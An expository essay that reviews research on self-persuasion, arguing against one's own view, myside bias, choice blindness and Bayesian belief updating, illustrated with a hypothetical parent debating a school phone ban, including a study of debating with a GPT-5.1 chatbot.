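In studies published in 1954 and 1956, Janis and King had people improvise speeches for a view they disagreed with. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports that the speakers' opinions moved towards the view in the speech, and moved further than those of people who only listened, or who read out a prepared speech and concentrated on delivery. Janis and King thought that the improvisers convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments and rehearsing them. On this account, Dana would change her mind because she had spent twenty minutes looking for reasons on one side only, and then judged the ban by what she had found.

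Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two things they know about themselves don't fit together. Dana knows that she supports the ban and that she has just written against it. A large payment would give her an excuse for writing. Without an excuse, she can ease the discomfort by deciding that she never liked the ban all that much. Festinger and Carlsmith treat the total dissonance as depending on this fraction:

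D ÷ (D + C)

In dissonance theory, the amount of dissonance is the fraction D/(D + C), where D stands for everything that conflicts with what a person wrote and C for everything that justifies writing it. With invented numbers, if D is 4 and C is 1, the fraction is 0.8. If a payment raises C to 12, the fraction falls to 0.25. The theory therefore predicts that people who are paid more will change their opinions less. If selective search alone explained the change, paying people more should not reduce it, and might even increase it by making them search harder.

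Festinger and Carlsmith tested this with 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was really a hired student, that the tasks had been fun. A control group skipped this step. Finally, an interviewer who didn't know which group a student was in asked how enjoyable the tasks had been.

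| Group | Average rating, from −5 to +5 |
|---|---|
| Control | −0.45 |
| Paid $20 | −0.05 |
| Paid $1 | +1.35 |

The students who received $1 rated the tasks reliably higher than either of the other groups did, as dissonance theory predicts. But they had used a sheet of ready-made phrases to tell a stranger something they knew was untrue, which is quite different from building a case against a school policy. Each group also had only 20 students after Festinger and Carlsmith excluded 11, seven of them from the $1 group. Two of those seven had told the next participant that the tasks were boring. They were probably among the students least likely to persuade themselves otherwise, so excluding them may have made the effect look larger.

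### A test in 39 laboratories

Later researchers usually varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay, because someone who freely chose to write has less of an excuse for arguing against their own view. Croyle and Cooper found a very large effect (d = 2.40) in one such experiment, which had only 30 participants. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated a modified version with 4,898 students in 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024).

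In most of the laboratories, the students had up to five minutes to write arguments for higher tuition fees at their own university. The experimenters reminded some of them that they could refuse and simply told others to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, instead suggested other topics for the university to look into. The students rated the policy from 1 (strongly against) to 9 (strongly for).

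| Task | Before | After | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded that they could refuse | 1.60 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, simply told to begin | 1.66 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Suggested other topics | 1.62 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The average changes differ slightly from the gaps between the other two columns because not everyone gave both ratings.

Arguing for the policy made students more favourable to it than suggesting other topics did (d = 0.31). Reminding students that they could refuse made almost no difference, even though those who received the reminder felt much freer to decline. A shift nearly half as large also appeared among students who had written nothing in favour of the policy, because they had started so close to the bottom of the scale that they had little room to move except up. The students who had argued for higher fees were still firmly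 against them afterwards, so Dana might soften after writing against the ban but would be unlikely to change sides.

These results don't fit well with the version of dissonance theory in which free choice is essential. Other versions need only an inconsistency, and students who argued for the policy reported more discomfort and conflict than those who suggested other topics. However, the writers who reported the most discomfort ended up the least favourable to the policy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people change their opinions to relieve discomfort, unless those who changed had already relieved it by the time they answered. Vaidis and colleagues can't rule out that the students persuaded themselves with their own arguments.

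Miller and Wozniak (2001), in *Counter-Attitudinal Advocacy*, provide some evidence that choosing the arguments matters. Their 60 psychology students heard a lecture and a tape that argued against the idea that hidden messages can get people to buy things, known as subliminal persuasion. Some students then wrote down the arguments they found most convincing, including any of their own. Others outlined the arguments they had heard, and a control group wrote about extrasensory perception. The table shows how strongly the students believed in subliminal advertising, on a scale from 1 to 6.

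| Writing task | Right afterwards | About nine weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments they found most convincing | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Outline of the arguments they had heard | 2.65 | 3.29 |
| Extrasensory perception | 2.95 | 3.20 |

The outlines were slightly longer than the essays on arguments students found convincing, so the effort of writing doesn't seem to explain the difference. Students who had chosen their own arguments were also the least interested in buying subliminal self-help tapes, in a survey that appeared to come from the campus bookstore. The groups were small, though, and the later difference between those who chose arguments and those who wrote outlines narrowly missed statistical significance. All the students had just heard experts argue one side of a factual question, whereas Dana would be arguing about a policy with reasonable points on both sides. Still, it seems better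 to ask her for the objections she finds most convincing than to have her summarise a leaflet by the ban's opponents.

### Debaters with a randomly assigned side

Schwardmann and colleagues tested self-persuasion outside the laboratory, at four international debating competitions. The organisers assigned debaters to a side at random and gave them 15 minutes to prepare, with no research allowed. The 473 debaters answered questions just before they spoke and again after about an hour of debate.

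One set of questions concerned facts that would help one side. For example, when the motion expressed regret about freedom of movement in the European Union, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British survey respondents thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Debaters also estimated the chance that the side proposing the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. This question excluded their own debate so that it measured their confidence in the case rather than in themselves. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning money.

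Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups' factual beliefs did not differ. After 15 minutes of preparation, those proposing the motion rated facts that favoured it 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than those opposing it did, and were 5.9 points more confident in the case for the motion. These gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with an average of 0.87 standard deviations in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. Judges who answered the same factual questions without having to argue were roughly halfway between the two sides, so each side had moved only three or four points, and few debaters can have changed their minds completely.

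The debate itself did not reliably widen or narrow the gaps. Debaters had evidently listened to their opponents, because they could give an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side afterwards, up from 2.8. At the two online competitions, about 80% of the post-debate gap in factual beliefs remained at the end of the qualifying rounds, on the second day. Raising the prize for accurate answers from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the debaters were just saying what suited their side. More experienced debaters showed about half as much self-persuasion as others about facts, but just as much in their confidence.

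These results fit selective search better than dissonance. Debaters have to argue whichever side they are assigned, so they should feel little discomfort about it. Schwardmann and colleagues also found that part of the effect came from debaters putting more effort into arguments for their assigned side. The debaters then seem to have judged the motion as if they had looked equally hard for arguments on both sides.

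The size of the effect varied a lot between motions. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, self-persuasion about facts was more than three times the average. An organiser may therefore not get the same result from a debate about phones as from one about immigration.

### How the same effect can soften or harden division

If people move towards whichever side they argue, the side they are assigned determines whether the exercise brings two groups closer. Suppose supporters of the phone ban average 6 on the seven-point scale, opponents average 2, and everyone moves half a point towards the side they argue.

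| Who argues what | Supporters afterwards | Opponents afterwards | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone argues the side they reject | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Everyone argues their own side | 6.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Half of each group argues each side | 6 | 2 | 4 |

In the last row, the movements cancel out, so the averages stay the same even though every individual has moved.

The debating competitions resembled that last row, because the draw assigned sides regardless of the debaters' politics. The gap in factual beliefs between debaters whose politics favoured the motion and the other debaters fell from 4.6 points before the debates to 1.4 afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that this gap fell because many debaters were arguing against their own politics, so the debates reinforced the gap between the assigned sides but not the political one. In ordinary politics, people mostly argue for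 the side they already prefer, so self-persuasion would add to their disagreement.

Budesheim and Lundquist (1999) found signs that class debates softened some students' opinions and hardened others'. They randomly assigned students in three courses to argue for or against their current opinion. Students who argued for their own opinion showed biased assimilation, while those who argued against it showed less. A teacher who lets students choose their sides may therefore make the class harder to persuade.

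The half-point shift in the table is the same for both sides, but real shifts probably differ. Someone who writes against her own view is likely to come across reasons she hasn't considered, while someone who defends it may only repeat what she already thinks.

### Writing alone or debating a partner

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, compared 151 students who debated a partner in an anonymous chat with 52 who only wrote. All had 25 minutes to prepare, and to earn the main bonus they had to persuade judges both that their argument was better and that they believed it. The table shows the changes among students who argued for the side they rejected. Positive numbers mean movement towards that side, or more warmth towards someone on that side.

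| Task | Opinion, right afterwards | Opinion, follow-up | Warmth, right afterwards | Warmth, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.91* | 0.73* | 0.45* | −0.15 |
| Debating | 0.61* | 0.50* | 0.26* | 0.37* |

\* Reliably different from no change

In the abstract, Gamba and colleagues report these changes in standard deviations, with an immediate shift in opinion of 0.91 for writing and 0.51 for debating. The results section gives 0.61 for debating and describes the changes as differences on the original answer scales. The figures are therefore more reliable for comparing groups than for judging how far anyone moved. Writing moved opinions more than debating did, whichever debating figure is correct.

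Students who wrote for their own side hardly changed their opinions (0.13), which supports the idea that repeating familiar arguments changes opinions less than coming up with unfamiliar ones.

At the follow-up two to six weeks later, the warmth students had gained from debating had lasted, but the warmth gained from writing had disappeared. Gamba and colleagues suggest that defending a position against live replies may make people engage with it more deeply and help the new feelings last. But students were not randomly assigned to write or debate, and few of them wrote, so the plausible range for writers' warmth at follow-up was wide (−0.60 to 0.30) and overlapped with the range for debaters (0.12 to 0.61).

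It is also unclear whether arguing for the other side produced the lasting warmth. At follow-up, students who had debated against their own view were not reliably warmer towards opponents than students who had debated for it. A civil 25-minute conversation might make people warmer towards opponents no matter which side they argue.

An organiser who wants to repeat the exercise may struggle to find volunteers. Only about 36% of those who wrote for the other side, and 25% of those who debated for it, said they would probably or definitely take part again without compensation.

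### Arguing with a chatbot

Gamba's students changed their opinions more when they argued against their own view, whether they wrote or debated. But in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) found that, with a chatbot as the partner, people who argued for their own side softened slightly more right afterwards. The researchers had expected arguing for the other side to work better, partly because of classroom studies like Budesheim and Lundquist's.

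The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, always argued fluently for the side opposite the one the participant had to argue. It opened with a provocative remark, as if at a party, and a typical conversation lasted 16 minutes. A supporter of voting by mail therefore had to answer objections to her view if she argued for it, and heard her view defended if she argued against it.

Of the 527 participants, 469 talked to the chatbot. The other 58 wrote essays alone, some for their own side and some against it. The table compares the chatbot groups with essay writers who argued the same side.

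| Side argued | Reduction in the gap in feelings | Opinion shift towards the opposing side | Understanding of the other side in the moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own side | Probably larger (d = 0.33, p = 0.058) | Larger (d = 0.43) | Better (d = 0.74) |
| Other side | No clear difference (d = 0.08) | No larger | Worse (d = 0.53) |

The chatbot helped people who argued for their own side, because it gave them the opposing case. For people who argued against their own side, using the chatbot was no better than writing an essay alone, and it seems to have made the other side's point of view harder to see. These comparisons are much less precise than the one between the two chatbot groups, because so few people wrote essays. They also can't show whether the chatbot had an effect because it supplied arguments or just because it answered back.

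People who argued for their own side with the chatbot expressed less support for democratic norms afterwards than essay writers did (d = 0.35). Nearly half of all participants had started with the highest possible score, so the scale was better at detecting losses than gains. The effect is still worth checking for before using such a chatbot with thousands of people.

### A partner's tone

Zhu and colleagues also varied whether the chatbot held a debate, in which it kept trying to win, or a discussion, in which it looked for common ground without necessarily giving way. When people argued against their own view, the discussion reduced the gap in feelings more than the debate did (d = 0.26), and they understood the other side better in the moment (d = 0.27). When people argued for their own view, the chatbot's approach made no significant difference to the gap in feelings.

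If Dana is arguing against the ban, an aggressive partner will try hard to defeat objections she has only just thought of. She may be happy to lose, because the partner is defending the side she really supports. A partner who says that the point about diabetes is a good one and asks how a school could deal with it gives her a reason to take it more seriously. This may explain why tone mattered more when people argued against their own view, but Zhu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

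The chance of a £1 bonus had less effect than tone. Among people arguing against their own view, it improved their understanding in the moment (d = 0.28) but not their feelings towards opponents.

### A possible delayed effect

Two weeks later, before the second session began, participants who had argued against their own view scored slightly higher than before on a questionnaire about how readily they generally take other people's perspectives (d<sub>z</sub> = 0.17). Their scores had not risen significantly during the first session. Among those who had argued for their own side, scores rose during the first session and did not rise further.

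Zhu and colleagues link the delay to the sleeper effect, in which people forget their reason for dismissing an argument sooner than they forget the argument. Dana might dismiss her own point about diabetes when the chatbot answers it well. Two weeks later, she may remember her point because she thought of it herself, but forget the chatbot's answer.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Zhu and colleagues did not plan the analysis in advance and present it as a source of hypotheses. About a third of the participants did not return, and the comparison with people who wrote alone included only 10 essay writers. Neither chatbot group showed a reliable change in perspective-taking over the whole study. People can also become more willing to take other people's perspectives in general without liking the ban's opponents any better.

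For people who had argued for their own side, the softer feelings towards opponents were gone by the second session. However, each participant had a new topic by then, and so rated a new set of opponents. Zhu and colleagues therefore can't say how long the softer feelings towards the original opponents lasted.

### Why a partner can reverse the result

When Dana works alone, she only has to think about the side she argues, but with a partner she encounters both cases whichever side she takes.

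| Task | Who makes the case for the ban | Who makes the case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, for the ban | Dana | Nobody |
| Alone, against the ban | Nobody | Dana |
| With a partner, for the ban | Dana | The partner |
| With a partner, against the ban | The partner | Dana |

If Dana defends the ban, a partner who opposes it finds the objections and puts them well, which she would otherwise have to do alone. If the partner is better at this than she is, she may hear a stronger case against the ban than she would by attacking it. She loses the advantage of having thought of the objections herself, but a modern chatbot can probably make up for that with better arguments. If she attacks the ban, the chatbot uses its skill to defend her original opinion instead.

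This explains the difference between the essays and the chatbot conversations, but not all of the difference between Zhu's results and Gamba's. In Gamba's experiment, the students who debated for their own side also heard the opposing case from a partner, but they moved only 0.19 towards it, compared with 0.61 for those who had to make that case themselves.

This may be because of who the students argued against. Gamba and colleagues always paired students who had started with the same opinion, so anyone defending their own side faced someone who was only pretending to disagree. A student who has had 25 minutes to prepare a case they don't believe is probably a weaker opponent than GPT-5.1.

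Preparation may matter as well. Gamba's students worked on their case for 25 minutes before their partner said anything, and Schwardmann's debaters had begun to persuade themselves within 15. In Zhu's experiment, the chatbot stated its position as soon as the conversation started, so people arguing against their own view had no time to become attached to their new arguments first. An experiment that varied both the partner and the preparation time could test this. Until there is one, it seems sensible to let people build the opposing case alone before anyone challenges it.

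### Becoming less sure by arguing for one's own view

People can also moderate their views while arguing for their own side, even without good counterarguments from a partner. *Meta-Cognition Predicts Attitude Depolarization and Intentions to Engage With the Opposition* reports two studies, with 276 and 495 participants, in which people argued for their own opinions. Those who felt little confidence in their attempt were more likely to become less extreme. Confidence also predicted whether people intended to engage with those who disagreed with them. Both links depended on how much a person enjoys thinking hard, but not on whether the audience agreed with them.

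If Dana tries to explain why the ban is a good idea and hears herself falter, she may wonder whether her case is as strong as she thought. Some of Zhu's participants may have had similar doubts when a chatbot picked apart their arguments. Struggling to think of objections can have the opposite effect.

It would be risky to design an exercise around it. People who felt unconfident may already have held their opinions loosely, in which case making a committed supporter feel unconfident might not moderate her views. It might just embarrass her. Someone who argues fluently for her own side could also come away even surer of it.

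### Imagining the opponent

Catapano, Tormala and Rucker found that people are less receptive to an opponent's arguments if they picture the opponent's life while writing them. Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone's Mind* (2019) describes their experiment on universal health care, in which the opponent was a fictitious 22-year-old man from Ohio with the opposite politics. People who only wrote arguments shifted by 1.52 points on a 100-point scale, and those who also imagined him shifted by 0.39.

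A later experiment with about 1,200 people used universal basic income as the topic. People who wrote arguments for the side they rejected, without imagining anyone else, shifted their attitudes by 5.51 points, compared with 1.72 points for people who took the perspective of someone with a different ideology. Attitudes shifted even more among people who imagined someone who shared their general political outlook but disagreed with them about basic income.

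These results support the explanation that people reject arguments that don't fit their values. If Dana pictures a parent who distrusts teachers and thinks schools have too many rules, she will probably write arguments that fit that parent's values but don't persuade her. If she pictures a friend who worries about screen time as much as she does but still opposes the ban, she is more likely to write arguments she could believe herself.

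Rucker also suggests that people dislike disagreeing with their own group and may adjust their views to fit in. Dana could then be responding to her friend's opinion rather than to the reasons she wrote down. If so, imagining a like-minded dissenter would work well for changing her mind but would do little to help her weigh the arguments.

The shifts were small, especially for health care. Kellogg Insight doesn't mention a group that gave two ratings without writing any arguments, and in the 39-laboratory experiment even students who wrote about something else shifted their opinions. So a shift of 1.52 points out of 100 could easily include some change unrelated to the arguments.

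Tormala's example, reported by Stanford GSB, suggests a better wording. To soften someone's opposition to stricter gun laws, he would ask them to think of reasons why such laws might be a reasonable idea. Dana could likewise write about why it might be reasonable to let pupils keep their phones. She would then look for reasons that seem good to her, as Miller and Wozniak's most persuaded students did.

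### Choices for an organiser

Suppose Dana's school wants to hold an evening where parents discuss the ban. If parents will be writing alone, it makes sense to have them all argue for the side they reject. If sides were drawn at random, which would be fairer in a competition, about half of the parents would spend the evening on the case they already believe. The organiser should also read what people write, because some will defend their own side anyway.

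If the school can provide a skilled opponent, human or chatbot, parents could defend their own view and hear the best case against it. This is less uncomfortable for them than arguing the other side, but the result depends heavily on the opponent. Pairing parents with each other is cheaper, but a weak opponent may leave them surer than before. Parents could also write alone against their own view and then defend it against a good opponent, though none of these experiments tested that order.

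Parents who argue against their own view need a partner who is willing to explore their objections with them. Gamba and colleagues reminded debaters during the chat to keep a conversational tone, and a teacher could easily do the same. Giving parents 15 or 20 minutes to prepare before they meet their partners would also help.

The school should ask about opinions and feelings before the evening, straight afterwards and about a month later. A single survey at the end of the evening would favour methods that quickly produce warm feelings, and could miss effects that take longer to appear. The later survey should ask about the phone ban and its opponents again, because answers about a different dispute can't show whether the change lasted. If there are enough parents, some could fill in all three surveys before taking part in the exercise, so that the school can see how much opinions shift without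 it.

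## Explaining why people still favour their own side

Most people who argue against their own view keep it, and most people who list reasons for both sides give a few more for their own. Suppose a researcher asks Dana for reasons on both sides, and she gives five for the phone ban and three against it. The difference has at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | In Dana's case | Prediction |
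|---|---|---|
| Inability | She can't think of any more objections. | Pressing her for more produces little, and more able people give more balanced lists. |
| Misreading the task | She thinks the researcher wants her to justify her answer. | A clear request for both sides removes the imbalance. |
| Self-serving argument | She looks for reasons she could use to defend the ban to other people. | Her reasons support whichever side she thinks is hers, and she is harder on other people's arguments than on her own. |
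| Belief conservatism | She gives the ban extra credit because she already supports it. | Her opinion changes less than new reasons seem to require, even if she will never have to defend it. |
| A record of earlier weighing | She considered the objections last year and lists only the ones that still worry her. | People who have thought longer about a question give more one-sided lists, and can say why they rejected the missing objections. |

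More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person. It matters in practice which ones are, because clearer instructions would help if Dana has misread the task, but there may be nothing to fix if she has already weighed the objections carefully.

### Inability and misreading the task

Inability to think of arguments for the other side explains little of the one-sidedness in people's first lists, since Perkins's students came up with many more once the interviewer pressed them. The students had also kept track of the question. On average they made only minor mistakes when they restated it, and they agreed with the judges 78% of the time about whether a point was relevant. Perkins notes that people typically run out of ideas within about five minutes without prompting, so they seem to stop searching long before they reach their limit.

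Misreading the task explains more of the imbalance. In Perkins's Experiment 9, a plain request for both sides removed most of it, although Toplak and Stanovich's students still favoured their own side after a similar request. Misreading is hard to rule out completely even when people are asked for both sides, because someone who supports a ban could think that five reasons for it and three against are a good answer.

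### Intelligence and one-sided lists

If people left out objections because they weren't clever enough to find them, more intelligent people should give more balanced lists. Perkins compared scores on a short intelligence test with the number of arguments people gave on each side.

| Group | Correlation with myside arguments | Correlation with otherside arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 20 high school students, first lists | 0.53* | −0.18 |
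| The same students, after prompts | 0.64* | 0.40 |
| 99 college and graduate students | 0.37* | −0.08 |
| 36 other high school students | Not reliable | Not reliable |

\* Statistically reliable

In two of the three groups, more intelligent people gave more reasons for their own side but no more for the other side. Perkins concludes that they used their intelligence to support their own case instead of exploring the question. He has no explanation for the third group.

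Toplak and Stanovich, by contrast, found no link between ability and myside bias. Perkins counted the reasons on each side separately, while Toplak and Stanovich measured the gap between the two counts. Suppose a typical student gives three reasons for her side and one against, a gap of two. If a more able student gives four and two, she gives more reasons on both sides, but the gap is still two. If she instead gives five and one, the gap grows to four.

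Perkins's college students resemble the student with five and one, so their gap probably did grow with ability, and the different measures can't be the whole explanation. The instructions may account for the rest, because Toplak and Stanovich asked for both sides and Perkins had not asked his college students for the other side. Able people may use their ability on both sides when asked. The correlation with otherside arguments, in the second row of the table, rose after the prompts, which gives this idea slight support, but with only 20 students even a correlation of 0.40 could be due to chance. The more able people did not give more balanced lists in either study, which is further evidence against inability as the explanation.

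### Reasoning as a way of persuading others

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber argue that people are one-sided because reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to judge their attempts at persuasion. In their view, reasoning can also help someone think alone, even though it didn't evolve for that purpose, just as people can run on feet that are better adapted to walking.

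Their argument starts from the risks of communication. People learn a great deal from each other, but a speaker may be mistaken or lying. Listeners therefore check whether they can trust the speaker and whether the message fits what they already believe. These checks protect them, but also lead them to reject some true and useful information. A speaker they don't fully trust can still persuade them by starting from something they already accept and showing that the conclusion follows from it. Speakers therefore benefit from being able to produce arguments, and listeners from being able to tell good arguments from bad ones.

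On this theory, it makes sense for speakers to look for arguments for their own side and leave the objections to their listeners. This becomes a problem when Dana reasons alone, because nobody is there to object. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber call this kind of reasoning lazy as well as biased, because people don't bother to check whether their reasons are good.

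If the theory is right, people should judge an argument more carefully when they think it came from somebody else. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 237 people, who solved five short logic problems and explained their answers. In a second round, they saw an answer and argument attributed to another participant for each problem and could change their own answer. On one problem, this argument was really their own, and the researchers told them that they had originally given a different answer.

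When the researchers revealed the trick, 53% of people said they had noticed it. Of the rest, 56% had rejected their own argument, believing it was a stranger's. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right answers, so they were not simply dismissing whatever a stranger said. In a second experiment, with 174 people, the rejection rates were 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones. These participants had given a quick answer before being asked to justify it. Most kept that answer, and they were about as likely to abandon a right answer (13%) as a wrong one (17%).

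People therefore seem able to find the flaws in their own arguments, but they don't seem to look for them. Belief conservatism could explain part of the result, because people who thought they had given a different answer had to reject the argument to keep that answer. It doesn't explain why they became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The experiments also used logic problems, which have right answers, so they can't show that Dana would judge arguments about phones equally well if she thought a stranger had written them.

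The philosophers Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran accept much of this evidence but doubt the conclusion. In *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, they suggest that reasoning is a conversation people have learned to hold with themselves, and that its main purpose is to work out what to believe. They point out that groups are quite good at finding the truth by exchanging ideas, which is surprising if everyone is only trying to win. Mercier and Sperber can reply that listeners benefit from accepting good arguments. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran concede that the tendency to look for support fits Mercier and Sperber's theory better than their own. If Dana only wanted to find out whether the ban would work, she would have no reason to prefer evidence in its favour.

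In another reply to Mercier and Sperber, Maralee Harrell argues that people without training are worse at producing and evaluating arguments than the theory implies. This inability should affect arguments on both sides, so it might explain why Dana's list is weak, but not why it favours the ban.

### Defending answers people never gave

If people look for arguments that support their own position, they should argue for the other side once they believe it is theirs. Researchers in Sweden have tested this using choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an answer or choice presented as their own is not the one they made.

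In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements about morality. One version included the statement that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. A slip of paper then came away from the form and reversed two statements, so that "forbidden" became "permitted", while the ratings stayed the same. When the researchers asked people to read out and explain some of their answers, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. Judges who read the explanations without knowing the original answers found that 53% of people had argued unequivocally against their original view at least once.

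During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, the same group tried this with party politics (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). They asked 113 people about 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, then secretly covered people's answers with forged ones that favoured the opposing coalition. People corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted an overall score that put them in the other camp. Their voting intentions moved about 16 points towards that camp on a 100-point scale, compared with about 2 points in a group whose answers were unaltered.

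The researchers conclude that 48% of participants were willing to consider switching coalitions. This figure overstates their flexibility, because it includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only 10% went from firmly supporting one side to firmly supporting the other.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether such changes last. They had 140 people answer political questions on a tablet, which then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. Some people only read out where their answer was, while others also gave reasons for it. Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers. The table shows how often people were on the opposite side from their original answer when they rated the same issues again.

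| Original answer | A few minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% |

Giving reasons seemed to strengthen the effect. Accepting an alteration moved people's opinions further than correcting one did, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale among those who only read out their answers and about 26 points among those who gave reasons. Strandberg and colleagues report the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people.

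But that comparison leaves out the people who corrected the alterations. Across all the altered answers in the first experiment, giving reasons made no reliable difference. People who had to give reasons corrected slightly more alterations (53% compared with 44%), so those who still accepted them may have held weaker opinions to begin with. Repeating the experiment makes chance a less likely explanation, but doesn't remove this problem.

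People can also explain moderate views they never expressed. At the first debate between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, researchers secretly moved voters' ratings of the two candidates towards the middle of the scale. Lund University reports that 94% of the 136 participants gave reasons for their apparently moderate views. Some credited their upbringing, and one Trump supporter said it was important to be open-minded. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests that people treat their survey answers as evidence of what they think, and then infer the reasons for those answers.

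These experiments are further evidence against inability as the explanation, because people could argue for the side they had rejected as soon as they thought they supported it. They also weaken the idea that people's reasons show how they reached their opinions. The participants had just expressed the opposite view, so they can't have reached the altered positions by weighing those reasons. So if Dana gives five fluent reasons for the ban, that is little evidence that she considered them before she made up her mind.

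It's less clear why people argued for the altered answers. In Scientific American's *How Political Opinions Change*, Philip Pärnamets, one of the researchers, and Jay Van Bavel suggest that people normally defend their opinions against criticism, but when the opposite opinion appears to be their own, they have nothing to defend against and can consider its merits. But people might instead have been as defensive as ever, and defended the altered answer because a researcher had just asked them to explain it.

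Some people may also have trusted the form more than their memory. In three experiments on choices between two items, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* found that people were more likely to report a switch if the experimenter seemed unreliable. Another objection is that the original answers were so shallow that they were almost random. In response, *How to change the opinion on opinion change*, an account of this work by the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, reports that the altered opinions lasted. That shows the alteration had a real effect, but not that people cared much about their original answer.

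People corrected alterations more often when their original opinion was both extreme and confident. But in the park experiment, people who had chosen the very end of the scale still missed 31% of reversals. The experiments therefore apply best to loosely held opinions, but they also apply to some stronger ones.

### When holding a belief is a reason to keep it

Philosophers disagree about whether belief conservatism is ever reasonable. One argument for it is that memory is limited. Dana may have read a careful report on phone bans two years ago and now remember only that it convinced her. If she gave up every belief whose grounds she had forgotten, she would have very few left. She would also struggle to plan anything if each new argument made her start again.

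If holding a belief were in itself a reason to keep it, people's opinions would depend on accidents, which is the main objection to this view. Suppose Dana and her neighbour know the same things about phones, but disagree about them because Dana grew up in a family that distrusted gadgets and her neighbour did not. On this view, both would be right to keep their opinions, although nothing they know about phones supports one opinion over the other.

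The argument from memory still holds despite this objection. If Dana once read a good report, her belief is a sign of evidence she used to have, and she can trust it as far as she has reason to think she formed it carefully. But she shouldn't trust it any more just because it is hers. Stanovich and Toplak recommend being especially sceptical of beliefs acquired early in life from parents and peers, because people probably never tested them.

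In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends the related habit of examining evidence against one's view more closely than evidence for it. People have limited time, and a result that contradicts their beliefs needs explaining in a way that an expected result does not. Scientists likewise spend more time on a measurement that conflicts with a well-supported theory.

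Suppose Dana examines a study in which a school's phone ban failed to improve pupils' marks, and discovers that the school hardly enforced the ban. She now has another explanation for the result, so she should give the study less weight than someone who never looked for a flaw. Her neighbour may examine a study in which a ban did improve marks just as hard, and find a flaw in that one. They could then move further apart, even though each is responding sensibly to the flaw they found.

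But Dana has not looked for flaws in the favourable study. If she realises this, she should trust that study less than if she had checked it. Kelly's argument therefore excuses much of the biased assimilation in people who don't notice they are doing it, but less of it in people who do.

### When a balanced list should change an opinion

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far evidence should change someone's confidence in a belief. If the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, it can be written in terms of odds:

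new odds = old odds × strength of each new piece of evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. A strength of 3 triples the odds that the belief is true, and a strength of 1/3 divides them by three.

Suppose Dana is 90% sure (odds of 9 to 1) that a ban would improve pupils' attention. She lists two reasons for it, each with a strength of 3, and two objections, each with a strength of 1/3. Whether she should stay at 90% depends on where her confidence came from.

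In the first case, she became 90% sure by watching lessons at another school before and after a ban, and all four reasons on her list are new to her:

9 × 3 × 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 9

Her odds are still 9 to 1, so she is right to remain 90% sure. A balanced list gives her no reason to become undecided, because it contains only part of what she knows.

In the second case, Dana was undecided until she came across the two supporting reasons, which raised her odds from 1 to 9. Only the objections are new:

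9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1

She should now be undecided. If she multiplies her odds by the weight of the two supporting reasons again because they are on her list, her odds return to 9 to 1 and she remains 90% sure, but only because she has counted those reasons twice.

A researcher would see the same list and the same unchanged opinion in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher would have to ask Dana before the exercise what her confidence was based on.

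Bayes' rule also shows how far Dana can reasonably distrust a study because it contradicts her. Suppose she is 90% sure that bans improve attention, and thinks there is a 50% chance that a new study is sound. A sound study gives the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one 50% of the time. If the study finds that a ban did not improve attention, she should lower her estimate of the chance that it is sound to about 26%. But she should also lower her confidence in bans to about 79%.

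She is therefore right to trust the study less because of its result, but she would be wrong to ignore it or to become surer of her opinion. She would also be wrong to return to her original 90% and weigh the study again as if its chance of being sound had always been 26%. That would count her existing opinion against the study twice and leave her about 85% sure. Stanovich and Toplak cite research showing that judging new evidence by what one already believes is rational in many circumstances, and they consider it unclear whether most myside thinking is an error.

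### Convictions and open-mindedness

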